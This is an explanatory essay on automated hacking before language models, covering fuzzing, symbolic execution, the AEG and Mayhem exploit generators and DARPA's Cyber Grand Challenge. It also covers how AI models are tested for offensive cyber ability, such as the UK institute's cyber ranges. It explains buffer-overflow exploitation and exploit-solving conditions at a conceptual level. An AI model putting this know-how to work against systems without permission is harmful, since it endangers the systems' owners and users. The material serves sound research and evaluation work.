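# Automated hacking before language models, and whether it would have led to AI hacking tests anyway

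## Software flaws, automated attack tools and the question about AI testing

Automated hacking is the use of programs to find and exploit flaws in other programs, with no person choosing the steps. Computer scientists had working systems that did this well before language models could write code. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (Bui and Iannone, 2025) describes about two decades of research on automatic exploit generation, in which programs produce working attacks. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, set seven automated hacking systems against one another in its Cyber Grand Challenge, which it describes on its *CGC* page as the first all-machine hacking tournament. AI companies and government institutes now run hacking tests on language models, partly at the urging of people who fear severe harm from advanced AI. Would security researchers have ended up running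 these tests without that urging?

### From a flaw to an attack

A hypothetical guest book program runs on a server. A visitor's computer sends it a message that must begin with a fixed four-byte marker. The rest of the message is the visitor's name. The program copies the name into a 64-byte stretch of memory, called a buffer, converting lowercase letters to capitals as it goes. The programmer forgot to check how long the name is.

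That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not permit. This type is called a buffer overflow. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (Brooks, 2017) lists 1,221 reported overflows for 2016, making them the third most common type of vulnerability that year.

The effect of an overflow depends on what comes after the buffer in memory. Suppose there are eight unused bytes and then the return address, which is the place in the code where the processor goes once the copying is done. A name of 70 letters spills into the unused bytes with no noticeable effect. A name of 200 As also overwrites the return address. The processor then jumps to an address made of As, where there is no code, and the program crashes. The message containing the As is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input or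 interaction that shows by its effect that a vulnerability is real, whether or not it gives the attacker control.

To take control, an attacker replaces some of the As with bytes that make the return address point to instructions of the attacker's choice. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes this as a standard use of such overflows. The message is now an exploit, meaning an input or program that uses a vulnerability for the attacker's gain. An attacker may first gain only partial control, for example with a message that changes the return address but can't yet point it anywhere useful. The whole sequence, from reaching the flaw through a crash and partial control to running arbitrary code, is called the exploitation ladder.

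The lower rungs are weaker evidence of danger than the upper ones. Many reported flaws are harmless in practice. Bui and Iannone point out that static analysis, which examines code without running it, often cannot show whether a flaw is exploitable. Running the program on a carefully built input can show this.

The guest book's owner can patch the flaw or mitigate it. A patch removes the flaw, in this case by adding one line that rejects names over 64 bytes. A mitigation is a general defence that leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit. For instance, many operating systems load a program at random memory addresses each time it starts. Two hundred As still crash the guest book, but the attacker no longer knows which address to write. Mitigations help, but Brooks notes that overflows were still among the most reported flaws in 2015 and 2016 despite address randomisation and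 overflow detection. Mitigations also make attacking skill harder to measure, because an exploit that works on an unprotected test machine may fail on an ordinary one.

### How programs search for flaws

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. *Fuzzing Symbolic Expressions* (Borzacchiello, Coppa and Demetrescu, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The fuzzer keeps a queue of inputs, picks one, changes some of its bytes at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed input makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the queue. It repeats this cycle indefinitely. The changes are crude and fast, such as flipping bits, adding or subtracting constants, deleting bytes or joining two inputs together. Starting from one valid guest-book message, a fuzzer would eventually join enough names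 to overwrite the return address.

Without a valid message, the fuzzer would probably not get past the marker, a fixed value of the kind programmers call a magic number. The guest book compares all four bytes at once, so a guess with three bytes right runs the same code as a guess with none right, and the fuzzer doesn't keep it. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values. The fuzzer that Goodman and Dinaburg describe ran about a million inputs an hour in a single process, so blind guessing would take one process around 4,300 hours on average, or six months. Some fuzzers avoid this problem. Borzacchiello and colleagues mention a tool, LAF-INTEL, that splits such a comparison into single-byte checks, so that each correct byte opens new code. About a thousand guesses, aimed at one byte at a time, would then be enough.

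Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that reach a chosen point or state, rather than guessing them. Each input byte becomes a symbol that can stand for any value from 0 to 255. When the program reaches a branch with condition *b*, the symbolic executor uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, to check whether the branch can go both ways. If it can, the executor splits the run in two. Each half keeps a list of the conditions that hold on its path, usually written π; one half adds *b* to its list and the other adds not-*b*. To get a real input for any path, the executor uses the solver to find values that satisfy every condition in π.

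This method can get past the marker. One of the two paths at that branch requires the first four bytes to equal the marker, and the solver can fill them in. If an executor followed the copying of a long enough name to the end, it would also detect the overflow, because the return address would then consist of input bytes.

Symbolic execution fails on the guest book because of the capital letters. The program checks whether each character in the name is a lowercase letter, and both answers are possible, so the number of paths doubles with every character. By the end of the buffer there are 2⁶⁴ paths, about 18 billion billion. Researchers call this path explosion, and *An Exploratory Survey of Hybrid Testing Techniques Involving Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing* (2017) notes that the number of paths may even be infinite in programs with loops that depend on the input. Concolic execution (from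 "concrete" and "symbolic") reduces the work by following the single path that a real input takes and using the solver to reverse one branch at a time. Even so, *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (2019) treats symbolic execution of an entire program as infeasible, and recommends the technique mainly for paths that random exploration rarely finds.

Fuzzing gets stuck on magic numbers, and symbolic execution has too many paths to explore, so researchers combined them. A tool called Driller runs a fuzzer until it stops finding new code. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), Driller calls the computationally intensive symbolic executor only at that point. In the guest book example, the solver would supply a message with the right marker, and the fuzzer would lengthen the name.

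Cyberdyne, the system that Goodman and Dinaburg helped build for DARPA's contest, also combined promising inputs. In their example, a game asks for the player's name and then sets a maze, and an overly long name does damage only on the high-score screen. An input that solves the maze and an input with a very long name are each harmless, but splicing them together triggers the bug. Goodman and Dinaburg caution that although any fault a fuzzer produces is real, a search that finds nothing does not show that the program is free of bugs.

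Some memory errors also don't cause a crash. The 70-letter name damaged memory without crashing the guest book. Developers therefore often fuzz a version of the program built with a sanitizer, which is checking code added by the compiler that stops the program at the first illegal memory access, whether or not it would have crashed.

The security field also has established ways of testing people. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players score by taking secrets, attacking services or defending them. Organisers might hide a secret string, the flag, on the guest book's server, where only someone who exploits the overflow can read it. In the attack-and-defence form that DARPA adapted for machines, each team patches its own programs while attacking its rivals' programs. Companies also pay outsiders rewards, called bug bounties, for reporting vulnerabilities in their products. Bounties bring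 in flaws from real software, but the hunters choose their own targets and rarely face the same task, so their earnings are a weak measure of their ability.

### Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

The AI-risk community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose main motive is preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It includes the nonprofit evaluator METR and the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Because the definition depends on motive, some cases are hard to classify. For example, a professional penetration tester may take a job at an AI safety organisation, and a government may fund AI testing for ordinary national security reasons.

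A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, to inform decisions about its release or safeguards. That purpose distinguishes it from a contest or a benchmark. In December 2023, OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds and planned responses. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top threshold, "Critical", if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

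The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a current example in December 2026. AISI, a government research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, tests leading models before and after release. Much of its hacking work uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into by itself. AISI explained in April 2026 that CTF tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion involves a sequence of dozens of steps across many machines. Its range at that time, The Last Ones, had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

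AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, which the institute built next. It simulates a company network with an expert-reviewed security design and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

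The models faced easier conditions in this test than they would at a real company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network was small and had automated protection but no defenders watching it, that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. However, the models might have done better with more time, a larger budget or a human helper. The test shows that the models can work out an attack on a hardened network unaided, but not whether they could do so unnoticed.

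The institute ran the test on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who want broader access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute's result may have influenced these safeguards, but the timing doesn't prove it, because OpenAI's own assessment also rated the model Critical.

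### Would the tests have come anyway?

The historical record can show whether the security field measured machines' ability to attack before anyone tested a language model for it. We can only conjecture whether that practice would have reached language models by itself, and if so, how soon and who would have done the testing.

The early hints are mixed. In *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2018) surveyed automated attack and defence systems for a security readership and concluded that the future of these systems was inseparable from machine learning. At least some security researchers therefore expected AI to take over this work years before language models were any good at it. But that doesn't mean they would have tested AI for this ability. Brooks complained in 2017 that researchers who analyse compiled programs had no common benchmark, tried their tools on different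 software and could hardly compare results. The Cyber Grand Challenge was meant to fill that gap.

Judging what AI safety work has changed requires estimating what would have been measured, when and by whom, if the AI-risk community had not existed. If security researchers were about to run the same tests, the community deserves little credit for the existence of hacking tests. It could still deserve credit for getting them run earlier, on unreleased models, or with a release decision that depended on the results. Even a year's delay would have been serious, because between April and November 2026 the institute's results went from one model finishing a weakly defended range in three of ten attempts to two models beating a hardened one in every completed run.

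Separately from the historical question, a performance baseline shows what existing tools achieve on the same task without a language model. Goodman and Dinaburg found that, with the right settings, their fuzzer could discover most superficial bugs within half an hour. A language model that finds the guest book's overflow, starting from a valid message, has therefore done only what a fuzzer could already do.

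## What counts as measuring a machine's ability to attack

Suppose a company runs a fuzzer on the guest book program for an hour, and the fuzzer finds three flaws. People could use that number as evidence about four different things.

The fuzzer's result is good evidence of target weakness, because the guest book had at least three flaws. It is also evidence of tool efficiency, especially if a rival fuzzer found only one flaw in an hour on the same computer. It is weaker evidence of attacking ability, meaning what a system can do to targets that are new to it, because the company doesn't know whether any of the flaws would give an attacker control. It is hardly any evidence of added danger, the extra harm that happens because the system exists. Added danger depends on who has the fuzzer, what they could already do without it and how quickly owners patch their software.

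These four can change separately. If the company patches the guest book, the target becomes more secure and the fuzzer stays the same. A faster fuzzer finds more flaws per hour but still can't write an exploit. If someone gives away a system that can write exploits, the danger rises even though the system's ability hasn't changed.

Security researchers have made similar distinctions. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) sorts the field's measures into vulnerabilities, defences, threats (including the power of attacks) and situations (the outcomes when attacks meet defences). *Identify Relevant Target Metrics* (2008), a set of training slides from Sandia, a US national laboratory, recommends combining a count of vulnerabilities with a model of the adversary to show which of them that adversary could exploit.

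Added danger is the hardest to measure, because most of the evidence comes from outside hacking tests. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows one way to do it. For each of several scenarios, such as a ransomware gang extorting a small business, it estimates the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI, and then how much that risk would grow if all of them made full use of it.

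### Five tests

A result measures a machine's attacking ability if it passes the first four of these tests. It measures added danger only if it also passes the last one.

1. The machine is the thing graded.
2. The grader checks success by its effect.
3. The tasks are fixed, and the machine has not seen them before.
4. The results allow comparison with other systems, with humans or with earlier years.
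5. Someone reads the result as a statement about risk.

Grading the machine itself matters because skilled people operate most hacking tools. If a person chooses the target and repairs a half-working exploit, the result measures the person and the tool together. A defender may need to know that combined result, but it doesn't show what the machine could do alone.

Effects matter because a program can wrongly label a flaw "exploitable", and a language model can report a success that never happened. To test whether a model can read memory that should be off limits, the grader in *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) puts a random number there, runs the model's exploit and checks that it returns the number. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, also relied on demonstrated attacks when they designed the scoring for the Cyber Grand Challenge.

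A system that chooses its own targets may succeed because they are easy rather than because it is skilled. A system that has met the task before may succeed from memory, which is a particular problem with language models because the published solution may have been in their training data. It is hard to give every system the same tasks and also keep those tasks unseen, since reused tasks eventually leak. Organisers can replace the tasks each year and run older systems on the new ones to keep results comparable across years. A score means little unless it can be compared with how people or other systems do on the same tasks. Breaking into six programs out of ten is impressive if the best human team manages two, but not if a free tool manages nine.

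The last test is whether the score was meant for someone who wanted to know how dangerous the machine is, rather than someone who wanted a better tool. The same score could help a government decide whether a system is safe to release or help a company sell a scanner. A measurement can pass this test and still estimate the risk inaccurately. A measurement made for a defence agency or an insurer that wanted to know how much damage an automated attacker could do would also pass, even if nobody involved was worried about advanced AI.

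### Why crashes and exploits give different rankings

Exploitation has several stages between crashing a program and fully controlling it. An attacker may first gain partial control, such as the ability to read or change some memory that the program should have protected. The attacker then extends that control, for instance by learning where the program sits in memory to defeat address randomisation, and redirects the processor.

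Crashing a program takes a different skill from controlling it. Any of an enormous number of long names will crash the guest book, so random changes work well. Very few of them put a useful address in exactly the right place, so someone who wants control has to work out what those bytes should be. A system can therefore be excellent at the lower rungs and poor at the upper ones. Here are invented results for two systems, each given the same 20 flaws:

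| Number of flaws with which the system... | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| reached the flawed code | 20 | 15 |
| crashed the program | 18 | 9 |
| gained partial control | 4 | 8 |
| ran code of its choice | 1 | 6 |

System A finds twice as many crashes as System B, but System B produces six times as many working exploits. A software maker looking for flaws to patch would probably buy System A, while anyone worried about break-ins should worry more about System B. Counting every crashing input would be even less informative, because names of 100, 150 and 200 letters all crash the guest book through the same flaw.

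The ranking of real systems also depends on which step is measured. Lee and Brumley used a 16-step version of the ladder to grade nine language models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the flaws and Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered 23. Gemini led at gaining partial control inside the engine, by 16 flaws to 13, and GPT-5.5 led at getting outside the engine's protective sandbox, by two to none. Gaps this small could be chance. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview triggered 37 flaws, about a third more than GPT-5.5. But it ran code of its choice through 18 of them, while GPT-5.5 did so through none under the same conditions, and that gap is too large to be chance.

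The ladder also has limits. Some flaws rarely cause a crash, so a crash count misses them. Lee and Brumley found this with V8's just-in-time compiler, whose flaws usually make it produce wrong code. The ladder also describes only one flaw in one program, so it doesn't cover an attacker who logs in with a stolen password, and it covers only part of a break-in across a whole network, like those in AISI's cyber ranges.

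### Bug totals, scanners, Metasploit and Pwn2Own

Yearly bug totals fail most of the tests. The overflows that Brooks listed for 2016 came from many people and tools examining whatever software they chose. The total rises when software gets worse, but also when more people look for bugs, so it can't separate the weakness of the software from the amount of searching, let alone measure any machine's ability.

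Scanner benchmarks are harder to classify, since they do grade machines. The US standards agency NIST has run six Static Analysis Tool Expositions since 2008. Toolmakers run their scanners on a set of programs from NIST, and researchers analyse the warnings. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) describe the sixth in *SATE VI Report*. It reused Cyber Grand Challenge programs for some test cases. They define recall as the share of flaws that a scanner finds, and precision as the share of its warnings that are correct. For a test set with equal numbers of flawed and sound examples, they prefer a third measure, discrimination, which credits a scanner for a flaw only if it flags the flawed code and does not flag the repaired version. A scanner that flags everything would have 50% precision on such a set but 0% discrimination.

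These are careful measurements of how well scanners find flaws, but not of whether they can exploit them. Flagging the guest book's missing length check does not show that a scanner could write the message that exploits it. NIST also avoids ranking the scanners. Its *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI* page calls the exercise non-competitive, and Delaitre and colleagues warn readers not to choose tools by its results. Christey, who helped evaluate the scanners' output in the first exposition, called the human analysis "neither reliable nor repeatable" in *Re: The Static Analysis Market and You* (2008).

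The OWASP Benchmark, from a nonprofit foundation for software security, does produce rankings. Its test cases mix real flaws with harmless look-alikes. OWASP subtracts the share of look-alikes that a scanner wrongly flags from the share of real flaws that it flags, and multiplies by 100. A scanner that catches 98% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the look-alikes scores 93. One that flags everything, or flags cases at random, scores about zero. The tasks are fixed but not unseen, because OWASP publishes the right answer for every case. OWASP also acknowledges that most of the cases are considerably simpler than real applications. Fluid Attacks, a security company, advertises a perfect 100% in its *OWASP Benchmark results* as a sign of product quality, and nobody would conclude from that score that the scanner is dangerous.

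Metasploit is a free framework for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It includes a library of exploits that people wrote for known flaws. In its automated modes, it matches these exploits to the software it detects on a network and launches them. Success is a real effect, since Metasploit either gains access to a machine or doesn't. But the number of machines it gains access to depends mainly on how many the owner forgot to patch and how many exploits the library holds. To measure its ability to attack, someone would have to run it on a fixed set of unfamiliar networks and compare it with other attackers. It would probably do poorly on flaws that nobody had written an exploit for, where a language model might do better.

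Pwn2Own, a recurring contest with cash prizes for breaking into up-to-date products, is an excellent test of whether an attack works, because contestants must carry it out in front of the judges. But the contest scores people, and although a winning team may have found its flaw with a fuzzer, the prize doesn't show how much of the work the fuzzer did. Pwn2Own would measure a machine's ability if a machine entered without human help. Until then, it is mainly useful here for showing what skilled humans can do.

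### When measurements become a tradition

A measuring tradition exists when researchers repeat the measurement, share the tasks, build on earlier results, and have institutions that keep the work going after its founders leave. Without these, researchers may know from a single good measurement that a machine once did well, but not whether machines are improving or how fast.

By this definition, NIST's series of expositions measured scanners. The expositions had institutional support and commercial demand. Several toolmakers told NIST that their customers had insisted they take part. This is a small piece of evidence that security buyers will push for measurement without prompting from the AI-risk community, although these buyers wanted to know whether a defensive product worked.

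Measurement was less developed in the wider security field. Pendleton and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of a security metric. They noted that a US research council had listed security metrics as a hard problem in 1999 and 2005, and that the problem was still on another such list in 2015. They also observed that most security papers did not address measurement, perhaps because it was enough to show that a new defence stopped an attack that had beaten the old ones. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) traces the evaluation of security measures to three related but different communities. One studied intrusion detection using collections of labelled attacks, and another grew out of security exercises. The field therefore had no single measurement practice that it could have extended to language models, though a smaller group within it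 might have had one.

### Two kinds of baseline

Anyone arguing about AI hacking tests needs two baselines. The performance baseline is how well older tools do, which testers can measure by running them. The counterfactual baseline is the testing that would have happened without the AI-risk community. Nobody can observe that testing, so the evidence has to come from what security researchers were already measuring, funding and planning.

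Comparing a language model with a fuzzer shows how much the model adds, but it doesn't show who would have tested the model. If a fuzzer finds every flaw that the model finds, the model has added little on that task, but security researchers wouldn't necessarily have tested it. Even if the model were far better than any fuzzer, the AI-risk community might not have been alone in noticing, because a company selling the model to security teams would have had good reason to measure its ability.

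Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for performance baselines in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that critics of open models, whose weights anyone can download, should assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. If *R*(*B*) is the risk with the baseline tools *B*, and *R*(*B* + *m*) is the risk once model *m* is also available, the marginal risk is *R*(*B* + *m*) − *R*(*B*).

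Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step method for assessing the risk that open models add. The analyst first identifies the threat, then the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

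Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal risk from open models low. Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, and defenders could use the same tools, offer bug bounties and layer their protections so that one flaw would not expose everything. The researchers also knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. Their judgement was reasonable in February 2024, but it covered only the models of the time and only finding flaws, not exploiting them. It also assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them.

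The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline can move. Suppose cyberattacks cost a country $100 million a year before language models, and each of ten successive models raises the cost by 5% over the previous level. Each release looks minor compared with the model before it, but after the tenth, the annual cost is about $163 million. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A company could use such a comparison to justify weaker safeguards once a rival had released a similar model with less protection.

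This objection applies only to baselines that change over time. Testers can meet it by comparing every model with the same set of older tools, fixed at a stated date. The date matters because the tools now contain AI. Kapoor and colleagues cite 2023 work in which language models helped OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, reach more code. A tester who used the newest fuzzers as the "existing tools" would be comparing AI partly with itself.

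Even comparing a model with a fixed baseline can understate the danger. Kapoor and colleagues note that sophisticated attackers already use automated tools. A language model that only matches those tools would still let more people attack if novices could operate it. Testers therefore need separate evidence about who could use the model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not even compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

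## Programs that wrote exploits before language models

Between 2008 and about 2021, researchers built programs that wrote exploits without a language model. Most used symbolic execution, a technique already used to find bugs, and added a condition describing what an attacker wants. These programs are the closest thing to an older performance baseline for exploit writing, but a fair comparison has to account for how much help each one had.

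### From patches and crashes to control

A patch shows an attacker where a flaw was. In 2008, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, described a program that used patches to generate exploits. It compared the old and new versions of a piece of software, found the checks that the patch had added and solved for an input that would fail one of them. Given the guest book's patch, it would look for a message with a name over 64 bytes.

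The researchers reported results for five Microsoft flaws, and the method worked on all of them. Comparing the two versions took between 17 seconds and about six minutes. Generating the input then took between 6 and 104 seconds, using the fastest variant that worked on each flaw. The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of the five. The method needs a patch that adds a check on the input, so it could not handle one that only made the buffer bigger.

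The researchers defined an exploit broadly. If *P* is the old program, *P*′ the patched one and φ a safety rule, an exploit is any input *x* for which φ(*P*(*x*)) is unsafe and φ(*P*′(*x*)) is safe, so an input that only causes a crash can count. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the researchers' tool automated only one of the many steps towards a working exploit. The objection was fair, though some of the inputs did real damage. One read protected files on a web server and another froze the whole computer. Three others at first only caused crashes, but the researchers gained control by repeating the attack until the target program's memory happened to have the right layout.

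Sean Heelan's master's thesis described a system that generated exploits from inputs that crashed a program. In *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia*, Heelan (2009) explained that the system traced how input moved through memory, then used a solver to build an input that redirected the program to the attacker's code. It handled three kinds of memory flaw, and one of its test cases was a real flaw in a large server application. In the thesis's first chapter, which a blog reposted as *MSc Computer Science Dissertation* (2010), Heelan notes that someone had to supply the crashing input and the code the attacker wanted to run, and that the target could have no defences except address randomisation. He also argues that the work could help defenders, because automated testing produces more crashes than developers can inspect and often only an exploit can settle whether a crash is dangerous.

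In 2011, a group at Carnegie Mellon University built AEG, a system that both found flaws and wrote exploits for them. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, described it as the first system to do both. AEG looked for an input ε satisfying Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε). The first condition is true if the input makes the program break a memory-safety rule, and the second is true if the input also gives the attacker control. AEG then ran the program on the input it had found and checked that this opened a shell, a prompt where the attacker can type any command.

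AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, averaging just under two minutes each. It saved time by ignoring inputs too short to overflow a buffer. KLEE, the symbolic executor that AEG was built on, found only one of the flaws by itself. AEG needed the source code, and the researchers did not try to get past address randomisation or similar defences. Ten exploits needed no human help, but for five the user had to specify the start of the input, and for one almost the entire web request. The 14 programs came from public lists of known flaws. Two of the 16 exploits used flaws that nobody had reported, but an attacker could reach these only through settings on the same computer, and the researchers called such attacks "not terribly exciting".

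### How Mayhem worked

Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues presented the group's next system, Mayhem, in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (2012). Mayhem needed only the compiled instructions that a processor runs, not the source code. Most buyers of commercial software receive only those instructions.

A simple guest book program illustrates the logic. It runs on a hypothetical machine where every memory cell holds a number from 0 to 255 and every address is in the same range. A message consists of a marker *m* and three characters, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. The program checks that *m* is 7, converts the characters to capitals and stores them in cells 40, 41 and 42. The buffer includes only cells 40 and 41, so the third character overwrites the return address in cell 42.

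Mayhem first runs the program with real values and tracks which data came from the attacker. Security researchers call this data tainted. Start-up code can run to millions of instructions, none of which depend on the message, so Mayhem lets the processor execute them at full speed. When the program reaches instructions that handle tainted data, Mayhem passes them to a separate symbolic executor, which treats *m* and the characters as unknowns. In a sample of 24 Linux programs, more than 95% of instructions were untainted. Executing only the tainted ones symbolically made the analysis about eight times faster.

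The check on the marker is a branch that depends on the input, so the executor adds it to the list of conditions for this path, called the path condition:

π: *m* = 7

When the copying ends, the processor loads the number in cell 42 into its instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction to run. That number came from *x*₃, so the attacker has at least partial control. To look for full control, Mayhem adds a condition for a successful attack. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ stand for the two instructions that the attacker wants to run, and let *T*(*x*) be the capital form of character *x*. The instructions must arrive intact in the buffer, and the return address must point to them:

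ε: *T*(*x*₁) = *p*₁ ∧ *T*(*x*₂) = *p*₂ ∧ *T*(*x*₃) = 40

Mayhem sends π ∧ ε to a constraint solver, and any message that satisfies both conditions is an exploit by construction. The number 40 is not the code for a lowercase letter, so *T* leaves it unchanged and *x*₃ = 40 works. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ aren't lowercase codes either, the solver returns *m* = 7, *x*₁ = *p*₁, *x*₂ = *p*₂ and *x*₃ = 40.

Suppose the buffer starts at cell 100 instead. The return address would have to be 100, the code for a lowercase d. The program changes that to 68, a capital D, and no other character becomes 100, so the solver finds no answer, even though many messages still crash the program. Mayhem would then try other paths, one of which might still allow an attack.

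Real programs often do the conversion with a table of 256 entries, using the character as the position to look up. The address that the program reads then depends on an unknown, and a simple symbolic execution tool picks one value for that unknown and carries on. If it picks *x*₃ = 65, the return address becomes 65, the condition 65 = 40 is false, and the tool misses the exploit. Treating all of memory as unknown would avoid this mistake but could overwhelm the solver.

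Mayhem fixed the address of every write, but kept a read symbolic if its range of possible addresses covered no more than 1,024 entries. It found the range by querying the solver repeatedly, halving the interval each time. It then replaced the lookup table with simpler formulas where it could. A table that converts lowercase letters to capitals needs only three, because codes below 97 stay the same, codes from 97 to 122 drop by 32, and codes above 122 stay the same. On one small web server, shortcuts for finding the ranges cut the number of solver queries from 217,179 to 242 and the time from about 31 minutes to 77 seconds. About 40% of Mayhem's exploits depended on symbolic reads.

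Path explosion was still a problem. An executor can keep every unfinished path in memory, which is fast until the memory runs out, or it can follow one path at a time and rerun the program from the beginning for each. Mayhem kept paths in memory up to a limit and saved the rest as small checkpoints. To resume a saved path, it ran the program normally on an input that satisfied the path condition, then switched back to symbolic execution where it had left off. Exploring every path through a simple Linux command with six bytes of input took about 25 seconds with all the paths in memory and 1,400 seconds one at a time.

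Mayhem wrote exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows. The quickest took two seconds and the slowest almost four hours. Two of the flaws were previously undocumented. For ten of the programs, though, the researchers gave Mayhem an input that already caused a crash. When they gradually shortened such inputs for six programs, removing a single character sometimes stopped Mayhem from finding the flaw in time. Only two of the 29 exploits arrived over a network.

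Mayhem also did not try to defeat address randomisation or data execution prevention, which stops the processor from running data as code. Cha and colleagues expected these defences to block most of its exploits on a protected computer. Q, an earlier tool from the group, could often rewrite a blocked exploit to get past both defences, but the researchers did not connect the two systems.

### The Debian study

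The most quoted figures in this field come from an attempt to test every program in Debian, a free operating system based on Linux. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) reported that Mayhem had examined 37,391 programs, found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that could open a shell. He put the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

These figures are inconsistent. At 28 cents each, 13,875 bugs cost $3,885, but 250 exploits at $21 each cost $5,250. Brumley also gives the computing time as three CPU-years, or five minutes per program, but three years divided among 37,391 programs is about 42 minutes each.

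The original study explains the prices but not the times. In it, Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, used a newer system called MergePoint, which merges many paths through a stretch of code into one formula. They give a seven-line example with 2¹⁰⁰ paths. MergePoint found its bug in 47 seconds, while Mayhem and three other tools failed to find it in an hour. The counts in their Debian study were lower than those in Brumley's article:

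| | 2014 paper | 2018 article |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 33,248 | 37,391 |
| Crashes | 2,347,420 | 2.6 million |
| Distinct bugs | 11,687 | 13,875 |
| Exploits that open a shell | 152 | 250 |
| Total cost implied by 28 cents per bug | $3,272 | $3,885 |
| Total cost implied by $21 per exploit | $3,192 | $5,250 |

With the 2014 counts, the two totals agree within rounding. Reid's *Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting* also traces the 28 cents to the 2014 paper, which estimated it from Amazon's prices for rented computers. Brumley's article therefore probably combines results from a later run with prices from the earlier one. Most likely, the 2014 study used about $3,200 of computing, and someone divided that sum separately by the number of bugs and the number of exploits.

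The 2014 counts are the most reliable, though the count of bugs is less certain than the count of exploits. Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues grouped crashes by the chain of function calls that led to each one and counted each distinct chain as a bug, so they could count one flaw several times or count different flaws as one. Cases where the input takes control of the program are harder to miscount. Of the 11,687 bugs, 224 let the input overwrite the instruction pointer, and the researchers confirmed exploits that opened a shell for 152, or 1.3% of the total.

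Even an exploit confirmed to open a shell may be useless to an attacker, because someone who can already type commands on a computer gains nothing by making an ordinary program open another prompt with the same permissions. Rebert (2013), in *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security*, reported that most of the bugs from an earlier run on 23,000 programs had no security implications. Mayhem had not tested network input, so a crash mattered only if the program had special privileges or opened files from people the user might not trust. The 152 exploits may include many that give an attacker no new access, so they are not a count of ways to break into Debian computers.

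### What $21 buys

Brumley compared Mayhem's price of $21 with what a hacker known as Loki earned at Pwn2Own in 2016. By Brumley's account, Loki demonstrated new flaws in Chrome, Edge and Safari and won $145,000 for three working exploits, or about $48,000 each. That is about 2,300 times Mayhem's price.

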